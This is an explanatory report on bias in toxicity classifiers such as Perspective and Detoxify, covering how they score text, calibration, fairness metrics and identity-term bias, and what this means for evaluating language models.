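# Bias in Toxicity Classifiers and Its Effect on the Evaluation of Generated Text

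## What toxicity scorers measure and where they are used

A toxicity scorer is a classifier that gives a text a number between 0 and 1 for how likely readers are to find it rude, hateful or otherwise toxic. Newspapers and websites use scorers to help moderate their comment sections. Researchers use them to measure hostility on social media, to clean the text on which they train language models, and to grade what those models write. Scorers tend to rate a harmless sentence as more toxic if it names certain social groups or follows the grammar of certain dialects. When researchers use a scorer to compare two language models, these errors affect the result, and the model rated less toxic may not be the safer one.

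The most widely used scorer is Perspective, a free online service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has run since 2017. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had targeted. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a toxicity score and scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. The service covers 18 languages.

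### From comments to a score

Building a scorer starts with a definition that tells annotators what to look for. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition depends on how readers are likely to react, regardless of the writer's intent.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, doubt the premise that toxic comments drive people away. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, which suggests that toxicity keeps some readers engaged. But the experiment measured consumption, while Jigsaw was worried about whether people speak up, so the result is compatible with the survey Jigsaw cited. In that survey, by the Pew Research Center, 27% of American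 internet users had held back from posting something after they saw someone harassed.

To get training data, Jigsaw asked workers on the Crowdflower platform to rate comments, including some from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Rieder and Skop report that at least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw then merged their ratings into one label. The workers' instructions covered rude, disrespectful and unreasonable comments, and also anything "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that this is looser than the public definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, whereas under the instructions only one was enough. Workers could therefore rate a polite comment as toxic if they expected it to make someone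 leave, or a rude comment as toxic even if they expected nobody to leave.

A neural network then learns to predict the labels from the words. In the version that Rieder and Skop describe, the system represented each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning. Training adjusted the network until certain words and combinations raised or lowered the score. This procedure doesn't teach the network why a comment is toxic, and the network has no information about who is speaking, to whom, or what the previous comment was. Because swear words often appear in comments labeled toxic, they raise the score even where they do no harm. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Perspective scored the comment "holy shit, you are perfect!" at 0.83, though every rater found it not at all toxic. Of 100 comments in the same study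 that Perspective had overrated especially badly, 82% contained profanity that the raters did not mind.

### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic. It does not measure severity, so a mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a DeepMind paper (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021), warns that a text scoring 0.7 is not necessarily worse than one scoring 0.5, because the higher score means only that the classifier is more certain.

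The literature disagrees on whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that a comment is toxic. Welbl and colleagues call the scores calibrated, as do Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) in *RealToxicityPrompts*, who conclude that the scores can be read as probabilities. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) interprets a score of 0.8 as meaning that around 80% of users would judge the comment toxic. But Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, hold that the score has no absolute meaning. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated because, according to Jigsaw's documentation from 2017, Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix found in hardly any real comment section.

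Both sides are partly right, because calibration is always relative to a collection of texts. A scorer is calibrated on a collection if 70% of the texts in it that score 0.7 are toxic, 20% of those that score 0.2 are toxic, and so on. Jigsaw used isotonic regression, which calibrates a scorer by fitting a curve that never falls, from the network's raw outputs to the share of toxic texts at each level. A curve fitted to one collection can be badly off on another with a different share of toxic text.

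A small example shows how badly. Take a balanced set of 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless comments, and suppose that 70 of the toxic ones and 30 of the harmless ones score about 0.7. Of those 100 comments 70 are toxic, so the score is right. Now take a forum where one comment in ten is toxic, with 1,000 toxic comments and 9,000 harmless ones. Again 70 toxic comments score 0.7, but nine times as many harmless ones do, 270 in all, and 70 out of 340 is about 21%. If only one comment in a hundred is toxic, the figure drops to 2.3%. In general, where *s* is the score and *r* is the share of toxic text in the new collection, the corrected probability is

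*sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)),

provided that toxic comments get the same spread of scores in both places, and that harmless comments do too.

That condition seldom holds exactly, so the only way to know what a score means on a given body of text is to have people judge the text. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) did this in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, using tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They drew 1,000 tweets, 50 from each 0.05-wide band of scores, and had five trained annotators judge each one by Jigsaw's definition. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 0.2 that a tweet was toxic. This is close to the result for the forum in the example, but the base rate may not be the whole explanation. The result also depends a good deal on who judges the tweets, since one annotator found 12 toxic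 tweets in the sample and another found 103.

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, found a gap in the same direction on comments about news stories. They used roughly 1,150 comments each from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and five crowd workers labelled each comment. On all three platforms, Perspective's scores were higher than the true share of toxic comments at every point on the scale. The size of the gap differed between platforms, so a comment scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit. After correcting for this, Wu and Resnick estimated that 7.75% of comments were toxic on Reddit, 9.39% on Twitter and 12.93% on YouTube. Adding up the raw scores as if they were probabilities gave far higher estimates.

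*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that raters found only about half of the comments scoring 0.9 or above to be toxic. This is weaker evidence about ordinary comments, because the researchers deliberately oversampled the kind of comment people disagree about and counted a comment as toxic only if the median rater called it at least moderately toxic.

### Thresholds and errors

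Most users of a scorer want a yes-or-no answer, so they pick a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic. Nogara and colleagues put the usual range at 0.5 to 0.7. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5, and Jigsaw recommended 0.8 for moderation. The choice can matter a great deal when there are few texts. Ivan Lewis, one of the candidates in the election study, received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten above 0.7. Vidgen and colleagues found that the dates on which he seemed to come under attack also changed with the threshold.

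Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the scorer flags as toxic. The miss rate is the share of toxic texts that it fails to flag, and the detection rate is one minus the miss rate. Raising the threshold can lower the false positive rate but can also raise the miss rate. Because the two rates have different denominators, a scorer with a low false positive rate can still flag more harmless texts than toxic ones when toxic texts are rare. Suppose that 100 comments out of 10,000 are toxic, and that a scorer has a false positive rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%. It flags 80 toxic comments and 495 harmless ones, so 86% of the flagged comments are harmless. Counting flags would give a toxicity rate of 5.75%, although only 1% of the comments are toxic.

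Accuracy hides a toxicity scorer's failures because most comments are harmless. Perspective's developers note in their documentation page *Model Quality* that perhaps one comment in a hundred is toxic, and fewer in most communities, so a program that calls everything harmless is right 99% of the time. They prefer AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A scorer that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Gehman and colleagues report an AUC of 0.97 for Perspective, and Vidgen and colleagues measured 0.899 on the election tweets.

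AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, which is how Perspective could rank the election tweets well even though a score of 0.7 corresponded to a 0.2 probability of toxicity. AUC is also an average over all pairs of one toxic and one harmless text, so harmless texts of one uncommon kind could outscore most toxic texts and barely lower it.

### Who uses scorers, and for what

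Jigsaw built Perspective to help moderators sort comments for human review, or to warn commenters before they posted. It advised against using Perspective to remove comments with no human involved. Reddit, *The New York Times* and *El País* have all used it, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Researchers adopted it at first because it was free and fast and gave a single number, and later because they wanted results comparable with earlier studies.

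Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases for papers that used or studied Perspective and found 241, which they sorted by use.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a baseline in research on toxicity detection | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure online discussion in social science | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |
| As the object of a critique | 18 |

These uses are somewhat hard to separate. One author sorted the papers by hand, and a language model used as a check assigned the same type of use in 80% of cases, though a second look at the disagreements changed only three labels. The team could not get the full text of another 57 papers found in the search, so the true total is probably higher.

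In the 83 baseline papers, researchers tested Perspective, usually against human labels. If those labels came from Jigsaw's own scheme, a good result shows only that Perspective reproduces the scheme. In 140 other papers, researchers used Perspective to measure toxicity, so its errors passed into their findings. Such studies can be very large. In one described by Nogara and colleagues, social scientists studied toxicity in 57 million comments across six language editions of Wikipedia to learn whether abuse made volunteer editors less productive.

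Filtering means scoring text and removing whatever scores too high before a language model trains on it. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective scores to filter C4, a large collection of web pages. Removing every document that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the collection, a cutoff of 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. Only 0.6% of the documents in C4 score 0.5 or more, so nearly everything the strictest filter removed was text that Perspective rated as more likely harmless than toxic.

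Gehman and colleagues set the pattern for using toxicity scorers to evaluate language models. They collected about 100,000 sentence openings from the web, had each model continue every opening 25 times, and counted how often at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. This produced too much text for annotators to read. But Perspective was trained on comments that people wrote in forums and discussions, and Welbl and colleagues point out that language model output falls outside both Perspective's training data and its intended use. Gehman and colleagues had found that their own judgements agreed with Perspective on 88 of 100 web documents and 80 of 100 texts written by GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. With samples this small, the drop could partly be chance.

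Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and it offers no direct help with switching to another. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat old Perspective measurements, which was already difficult because Jigsaw had retrained the model without always announcing it.

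Detoxify, a family of scorers that Unitary released in 2020, is the open alternative that researchers use most. Anyone can download it and keep a fixed copy. Its training data come from three public machine learning contests that Jigsaw ran on Kaggle. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for the first contest and about 2 million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017, for the second. The third asked entrants to build a multilingual scorer from both. Detoxify covers seven languages, and its developers warn that it treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* reports a correlation of 0.85 between Detoxify's and Perspective's scores on tweets, compared with 0.72 between Perspective's and those of OpenAI's moderation service. Because Detoxify learned from labels that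 Jigsaw collected under its own idea of toxicity, agreement between Detoxify and Perspective that a sentence is toxic is much weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent scorers would be.

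## What it means for a toxicity scorer to be biased

A toxicity scorer is supposed to treat texts differently, since an insult should score higher than a compliment. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses the term "unintended bias" for cases where a scorer also responds to something its makers did not intend, such as the word "gay" in a harmless comment. The paper distinguishes this bias from unfairness, which depends on how people use the scores. If a website deletes every comment above a threshold, the bias makes it harder to discuss gay life there. If moderators review all comments before publication and start with the highest scores, comments with the word "gay" appear sooner and other comments wait longer. If the moderators publish the whole batch at once, the same bias may harm no commenter. When researchers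 grade language models with the scorer, a model can get a worse grade just for mentioning gay people.

### Text about a group and text by its members

Dixon and colleagues started from a common definition in research on fair machine learning, that a model is biased if it performs better for some demographic groups than for others. Comments rarely come with information about who wrote them, so the team looked instead at comments about groups. They narrowed this further to comments containing one of about 50 identity terms, which are words that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf". Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) bases its definition on who wrote the comment, so a classifier should not wrongly remove harmless comments from one group of users more often than from another.

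A scorer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A gay man's joke to a friend may contain no identity term, and many comments containing the word "gay" are written by people who aren't gay. A scorer that treated the words "gay" and "straight" identically could still flag gay men's comments too often if it penalised a style of teasing common among them.

Studies of dialect come closer to measuring text by a group's members, but researchers seldom know who wrote the text. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) compares tweets whose wording is "black-aligned" with tweets whose wording is "white-aligned". Wording is a reasonable guide to African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many African Americans, but some of the people who wrote the black-aligned tweets are probably not black.

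### Five quantities that can differ

Researchers have called a scorer biased on the strength of at least five different measurements.

| Sense of "biased" | What differs between groups | Needs labels | Needs a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher average score | Mean score of all texts | No | No |
| Higher false positive rate | Share of harmless texts flagged | Yes | Yes |
| Higher miss rate | Share of toxic texts not flagged | Yes | Yes |
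| Worse ranking | Chance that a toxic text outscores a harmless one | Yes | No |
| Changed score after a swap | Score of the same text with another identity term or in another dialect | No | No |

A higher average score for comments that mention a group is the easiest evidence of bias to find, but also the weakest. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, had crowd workers label 1.8 million forum comments for toxicity and 450,000 of them for the identities they mentioned. About 8% of all comments were labeled toxic, compared with 13.7% of those that mentioned women and 28.4% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people. Even a scorer that made no mistakes would give comments about gay people a higher average there. Part of the difference may also come from the workers, if they judged comments about gay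 people more harshly, and averages cannot separate the two explanations.

### From equality differences to three AUCs

Dixon and colleagues measured bias by the spread of error rates across identity terms. They wrote templates such as "I am ..." and "I hate all ...", filled the gap with each term in turn, and got 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For a set *T* of terms they then calculated

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

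False negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

where each sum runs over every term *t* in *T*. FPR is the false positive rate on the whole test set, FPRₜ is the rate on sentences that contain *t*, and FNR and FNRₜ are the corresponding miss rates. If both sums are zero, every term has the same error rates, a condition known as equalised odds.

These sums do not show which groups have error rates that differ from the overall rate, or whether those rates are higher or lower. With 50 terms, a false positive equality difference of 0.5 could mean that 25 terms are one percentage point above the overall rate and 25 are one point below, or that a single term is 25 points above and all the others are half a point below. The sums also depend on the threshold. Dixon and colleagues chose the one at which the false positive rate equalled the miss rate on ordinary comments, but most users of a scorer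 choose a different threshold or sort by score without one.

AUC needs no threshold, but it can fail to reveal bias when calculated separately for each group. Dixon and colleagues simulated a scorer that gave higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic and harmless alike. Its AUC was 0.93 for each of the words "short", "tall" and "average", because within each group toxic comments still tended to score higher than harmless ones. So they proposed pinned AUC, which is calculated on texts from the group mixed with an equal number from the whole collection. Pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two.

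Pinned AUC depends on the share of each group's test texts that are toxic. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* by deleting half of the harmless test sentences containing "gay" without changing the scorer. The pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as though the bias had shrunk. An AUC averages over pairs of one toxic and one harmless text, and this bias shows up mainly in pairs that match a harmless sentence about gay people with a toxic sentence from the wider collection. The deletion reduced such pairs from a quarter of all pairs to about 17%. In real comments the toxic share differs from group to group, so pinned AUC would distort most comparisons.

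Jigsaw's replacement treats each kind of pair separately. Let *D*⁻ and *D*⁺ be the harmless and toxic background texts, which do not mention the group, and let *D*g⁻ and *D*g⁺ be the harmless and toxic texts that mention it.

| Metric | Definition | What a low value reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | AUC(*D*g⁻ + *D*g⁺) | The scorer confuses toxic and harmless texts about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | AUC(*D*⁺ + *D*g⁻) | Harmless texts about the group outscore toxic background texts, so false positives are likely |
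| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | AUC(*D*⁻ + *D*g⁺) | Toxic texts about the group score below harmless background texts, so misses are likely |

For sentences containing the word "gay", Borkan and colleagues report that the first public version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, a background-negative, subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC of 1.0 and a background-positive, subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC of 0.57, where "positive" means toxic. The scorer could tell toxic sentences containing the word from harmless ones, but it scored these sentences too high as a group. For "homosexual", the BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not.

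Three numbers for each of many groups are hard to compare between scorers. *HateXplain* (2020), a dataset for detecting hate speech, condenses each metric over ten groups with a power mean,

((1/*N*) Σ *m*ₛᵖ)^(1/*p*),

where *m*ₛ is the metric for group *s* and *N* is the number of groups. A negative *p* pulls the result towards the worst group. If nine groups have an AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.5, the ordinary mean is 0.905, but with *p* = −5 the power mean is about 0.74.

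The three AUCs register a shift in scores only when it puts some toxic and harmless texts in the wrong order. Suppose that every toxic text scores 0.9, harmless texts about one group score 0.6, and all other harmless texts score 0.2. All three AUCs are then perfect, and a threshold of 0.7 produces no errors, but a threshold of 0.5 flags every harmless text about the group. Borkan and colleagues added a measure for such shifts, the average equality gap. For harmless texts it is

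½ − P(a harmless background text outscores a harmless text about the group).

It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, with zero meaning no tendency either way, and in this example it is 0.5.

When a benchmark uses a fixed threshold, as Gehman and colleagues' does, its results depend more on the error rates at that threshold than on the AUCs. None of these measures identifies the cause of a disparity. Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers could measure Perspective's biases but not trace them to a source, because Jigsaw had disclosed too little about its data and annotators.

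### Why the criteria conflict

Even with perfect labels, researchers cannot require a scorer to meet every definition of fairness at once. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 comments, of which 10% are toxic in group A and 20% in group B. A scorer that detects 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in both groups satisfies equalised odds, because its error rates are the same for each group. However, its precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, differs. In group A it flags 80 toxic comments and 90 harmless ones, so its precision is 47%. In group B it flags 160 toxic comments and 80 harmless ones, so its precision is 67%. A moderator who accepted every flag would be wrong about more than half of the flagged comments in group A and a third of those in group B.

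Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that ties these quantities together:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

where *p* is the share of texts that are toxic and PPV is the precision. To raise precision in group A to 67% while still detecting 80% of toxic comments, the scorer would need a false positive rate of 4.4% there, less than half the rate in group B. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) makes the same point in general terms: equal detection and equal precision are compatible if the false positive rates may differ. Keeping the false positive rate at 10% and improving detection instead would not work, because detection in group A would have to reach 180%.

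Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were accurate. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with such different base rates an imperfect program cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates across the two groups.

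A similar conflict arises without any threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions. Applied to toxicity, they are that scores are calibrated within each group, that harmless texts have the same average score in both groups, and that toxic texts do too. Let *a* be the average score of a group's toxic texts and *b* that of its harmless ones. If the scores are calibrated, the average over the whole group equals *p*, the share that is toxic, so

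*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *p*, and therefore *b* = (1 − *a*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *a* is 0.7, harmless comments score an average of 0.033 in group A and 0.075 in group B. The groups can have the same *a* and *b* only if they have the same share of toxic text, or if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, which means the scorer never errs. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, so relaxing each condition slightly does not help much.

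Evaluators therefore have to choose a criterion, and the choice depends on how they will use the scorer. Equal error rates have a practical advantage for comparing how toxic two collections are, because any scorer better than guessing will then put the collections in the right order. In the example, the scorer flags 17% of group A and 24% of group B, so the measured gap is seven points instead of ten but in the right direction. Equal precision alone doesn't guarantee the right order, because the scorer might detect far less of the toxic text in one group.

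### A sample with more insults

Error rates also depend on which harmless texts a sample contains. Suppose a scorer flags 40% of harmless tweets that contain a friendly insult and 1% of other harmless tweets, whatever the dialect. If friendly insults make up 5% of the harmless tweets in one dialect sample and 20% in another, the false positive rates are about 3% and 9%. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this problem infra-marginality. They argue that such gaps often reflect the make-up of the groups more than the quality of the decisions, and they prefer to apply one threshold to the most accurate estimate available for each case.

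Their argument only partly applies to toxicity. It requires accurate labels, as they acknowledge, but toxicity is defined by how readers react, so there is no separate fact to check the annotators' labels against. The 40% error rate on friendly insults in the example is also still a failing, and it mainly affects people who exchange them. The calculation shows only that the scorer is reacting to insults and not to dialect itself, which matters when choosing how to fix it.

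Applying one rule to everybody can also be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a score that ignored gender overstated the risk for women. Similarly, according to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, African Americans typically use the form of the n-word ending in "-a" innocuously, so a scorer that treated it as equally hostile in every dialect would overstate the toxicity of their tweets.

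One response is to adjust for the content of the samples. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) tested six scoring methods on texts from YouTube and Twitter and on two sets of spoken interviews. It isolated the effect of AAE expressions by controlling for parts of speech, word categories, and overall meaning as represented by a language model. Most of the methods still showed bias. Such controls may also hide some of the bias, because a dialect consists partly of the grammar and vocabulary they adjust for.

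A low false positive rate for a group can be a sign that a scorer serves that group poorly. Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually made the risk scores for black defendants less informative, and the false positive rate for that group fell. It matched the rate for white defendants only when the scores were barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.57. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found something similar in working systems. They tested three guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a text breaks a safety policy, on harmless and hateful sentences in eleven languages. All three flagged a smaller share of harmless sentences in Hindi written in Latin letters than in any other language, so Hindi speakers looked the best treated on false positives alone. But the models also missed 72%, 77% and 40% of the Hindi sentences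 that expressed hatred without slurs or swearing, more than in any other language. Each model's AUC in Hindi was 0.54.

### Swapping one word

The swapped-term test sidesteps differences between samples by changing a single word. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, gave a scorer the sentence "Some people are gay", which scored 0.98, and then "Some people are straight", which scored 0.02. They call a scorer fair in this sense if

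|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ ε

for every text *x* and every version *x*′ with another identity term in place of the original, where *f* is the score and ε is a small tolerance. The average of these differences gives a single figure for a whole collection. It was 0.14 for their scorer on short harmless comments from an internet forum. Nobody has to label the texts to calculate it, although the researcher still has to decide which swaps ought to leave the score unchanged.

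"That's so gay" and "That's so straight" should not get the same toxicity score, because people use "gay" but not "straight" as an insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric and warn that forcing equal scores on them can hurt the more vulnerable group. To test the effect of equal scores, they trained a version of the scorer with a heavy penalty for scoring a text differently when its identity term was swapped. This version missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterpart, so such pairs explain only about a third of the newly missed comments.

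Garg and colleagues mostly applied the test to harmless comments, where asymmetric pairs should be rarer. They admit that some remain, since a harmless mention of "black power" becomes "white power" after a swap. Some swaps produce nonsense, as when "straight" describes a road. Others need more than one change. For example, "Christians go to church" has to become "Jews go to temple".

Passing the test is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a scorer that gave every text the same score would pass. Garg and colleagues trained one version of a scorer after replacing the listed identity terms with a single placeholder, and it scored "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61 each. At a threshold of 0.5, it would now flag both harmless sentences. Swapping dialects is even harder than swapping identity terms, because someone has to rewrite the whole sentence and judge whether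 it still means the same thing.

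## Text that names a social group

A scorer can rate "I am a gay man" as toxic even if annotators labelled every comment in its training data correctly. Online, people often name certain groups to attack them, and a scorer trained on such comments learns to associate the name with abuse.

### How an identity term becomes a false signal

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw traced the problem to the 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages on which they had trained a classifier. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. These figures imply that about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The same calculation gives 48% for "queer", 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "Muslim" and 6% for "heterosexual".

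Training adjusts the network a little each time it scores a comment wrongly. If an insult containing "gay" scores too low, the adjustment raises the score for the words in it, including "gay". A harmless comment containing the word has the opposite effect, but there were fewer of those, roughly 270 compared with 370 toxic ones. The network can take neighbouring words into account, so it could in principle learn to distinguish an insult from a discussion of marriage law. But it needs enough harmless examples to do so, and it had hardly any for rarer words such as "transgender", which appeared in about 26 of the 127,820 comments. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so a short harmless sentence with an identity term resembles abuse in both length and wording.

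Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson for software developers, explains why Jigsaw did not notice the problem in Perspective at first. Perspective did well on its test data, and the team had checked the annotators' labels. Users then found that harmless comments with identity terms scored too high. The team checked again and found that most training comments with terms for race, religion or gender were toxic, and that annotators had labelled them correctly. More careful labelling would therefore not have helped, nor would a bigger test set with the same imbalance, because a classifier that treats these terms as toxic would still be right about most of the comments that contain them.

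Naming a social group had a large effect on toxicity scores. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020) lists scores that Perspective gave in August 2017. "I am a man" scored 0.20, "I am a gay man" 0.57, "I am a white man" 0.66, "I am a black man" 0.80 and "I am a gay black woman" 0.87. A scorer trained without any correction gave 0.82 to "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", an example Jigsaw gives in slides published by the conference organiser Data Council.

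The Wikipedia word counts do not fully explain Perspective's scores. By the calculation above, 11% of comments containing "black" and 12% of those containing "white" were toxic, barely more than average, yet both words raised the score more than "gay" did. Perspective's training data also included comments from other sources, where a larger share of the comments containing these words may have been toxic.

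### Adding harmless examples

Since the training data lacked harmless uses of identity terms, Dixon and colleagues added some. For each of the most affected terms, they added Wikipedia passages containing it until the toxic share of texts with that term matched that of the whole collection, within each range of text lengths. To save labelling work, they assumed that the passages were harmless. They checked 1,000 of them, and 99.5% were.

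The method added 4,620 passages, less than 4% of the original data. The team trained one scorer on the original comments, one on the original comments plus these passages, and one on the original comments plus 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles, to check whether any extra encyclopedia text would help. They trained each version ten times and tested it on ordinary comments and on their 77,000 template sentences.

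| Training data | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, templates | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.1 | 36.7 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.7 | 36.9 |
| With chosen passages | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.9 | 30.7 |

The chosen passages reduced the spread of false positive rates between terms by 29%, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments, while the random passages didn't help. The equality differences are probably totals over all ten training runs, because about 50 terms cannot produce a total above 50 in a single run. If so, the false positive rate for a typical term was roughly 15 percentage points away from the overall rate before the fix and roughly 10 points away after.

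The method also depends on somebody listing the right words in advance. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge this and mention "white" and "black" as difficult cases because people use both words in many contexts.

### The 2019 competition and terms for disability

In 2019 Jigsaw ran its second Kaggle contest, Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification, using the Civil Comments data. The ranking combined overall AUC with the three group AUCs of Borkan and colleagues, so a high overall AUC alone was not enough to win.

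In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) counted 4,889 comments in the contest data that mentioned mental illness, of which 21% were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Words such as "homeless", "guns" and "drugs" were unusually common in these comments, so a scorer could also learn to associate mental illness with those subjects. Other types of disability each appeared in fewer than 100 comments, too few for a scorer to learn much about a word like "deaf".

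Hutchinson and colleagues at Google also tested Perspective. It gave "I am a tall person" a toxicity score of 0.03, "I am a blind person" 0.39, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. Supportive sentences also scored high, with "I will fight for people with mental illnesses" at 0.54.

The team then repeated the test on ordinary writing, taking 1,000 Reddit sentences that contained "he" or "she" and replacing the pronoun with each of 56 phrases for people with disabilities. Phrases that US guidelines recommend, such as "a person with depression", raised the score by 0.007 on average. Phrases that the guidelines advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. Some of that larger increase is appropriate, since several of the phrases are insulting. The 0.007 increase is far smaller than the gaps between the short sentences, probably because the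 other words in a longer sentence dilute the effect. Short templates are good for detecting this bias, but they exaggerate its size in ordinary text. Recommended phrases for some disabilities raised the score by more than the 0.007 average.

In *Automated Ableism*, Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) compared the original version of Detoxify, trained on data from Jigsaw's first contest, with an "unbiased" version trained on the 2019 data. They replaced "disability" and "disabled" in Reddit posts and tweets about disability with everyday terms such as "deaf", "blind" and "autistic". The original version gave these texts an average score of 0.48, and the "unbiased" version gave them 0.25. With terms for people without disabilities, such as "neurotypical", the averages were 0.08 and 0.06, so the gap was about half as large in the "unbiased" version. On short templates such as "I have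 a ... friend", however, the everyday terms raised the "unbiased" version's score by 0.10 and the original's by only 0.06. Part of the increase may be justified, because one of the terms was "mentally handicapped", which many readers find offensive.

### How far the fix reached in Perspective

A Jigsaw spokesperson told Fortune (2019) that Perspective, like other machine learning systems, was susceptible to bias, but that Jigsaw had made great strides in reducing it. This defence has considerable merit. Users noticed the flaw first, but Jigsaw explained the cause, published a remedy and released data that anyone could use to study the problem. Hartmann and colleagues write in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that such openness is rare among commercial providers. They add that critics could document Perspective's failures so thoroughly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that the amount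 of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse than closed competitors.

When Jiang and Vosoughi retested Perspective in 2020, its scores had clearly improved on the best-known sentences from 2017, but they found many errors elsewhere. "Oh shit! Is that a spider web?" scored 0.91, while a tweet that called immigrants "illegals" and "INVADERS" scored 0.47. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scores 0.32, and the same sentence with "French man" scores 0.03. Neither would count as toxic at a threshold of 0.5, but a filter that removed everything above 0.2, like one that Welbl and colleagues tried on web pages, would delete only the first.

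Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, checked whether the improvement carried over to new sentences. They took 2,671 words from the transcripts of three American news programmes and put each word into five neutral templates, such as "We wrote ... on the page". Words that scored 0.5 or more in at least one template included "gay", "Muslim", "Jew", "women" and "LGBT". Hede and colleagues conclude that Jigsaw had reduced the bias in templates like "I am ..." but that the bias reappeared in others. The test is harsh, since one high score out of five counts as a failure and few people would write "We wrote gay on the page". In the actual programmes, only one passage that people had rated as civil or borderline scored above 0.5.

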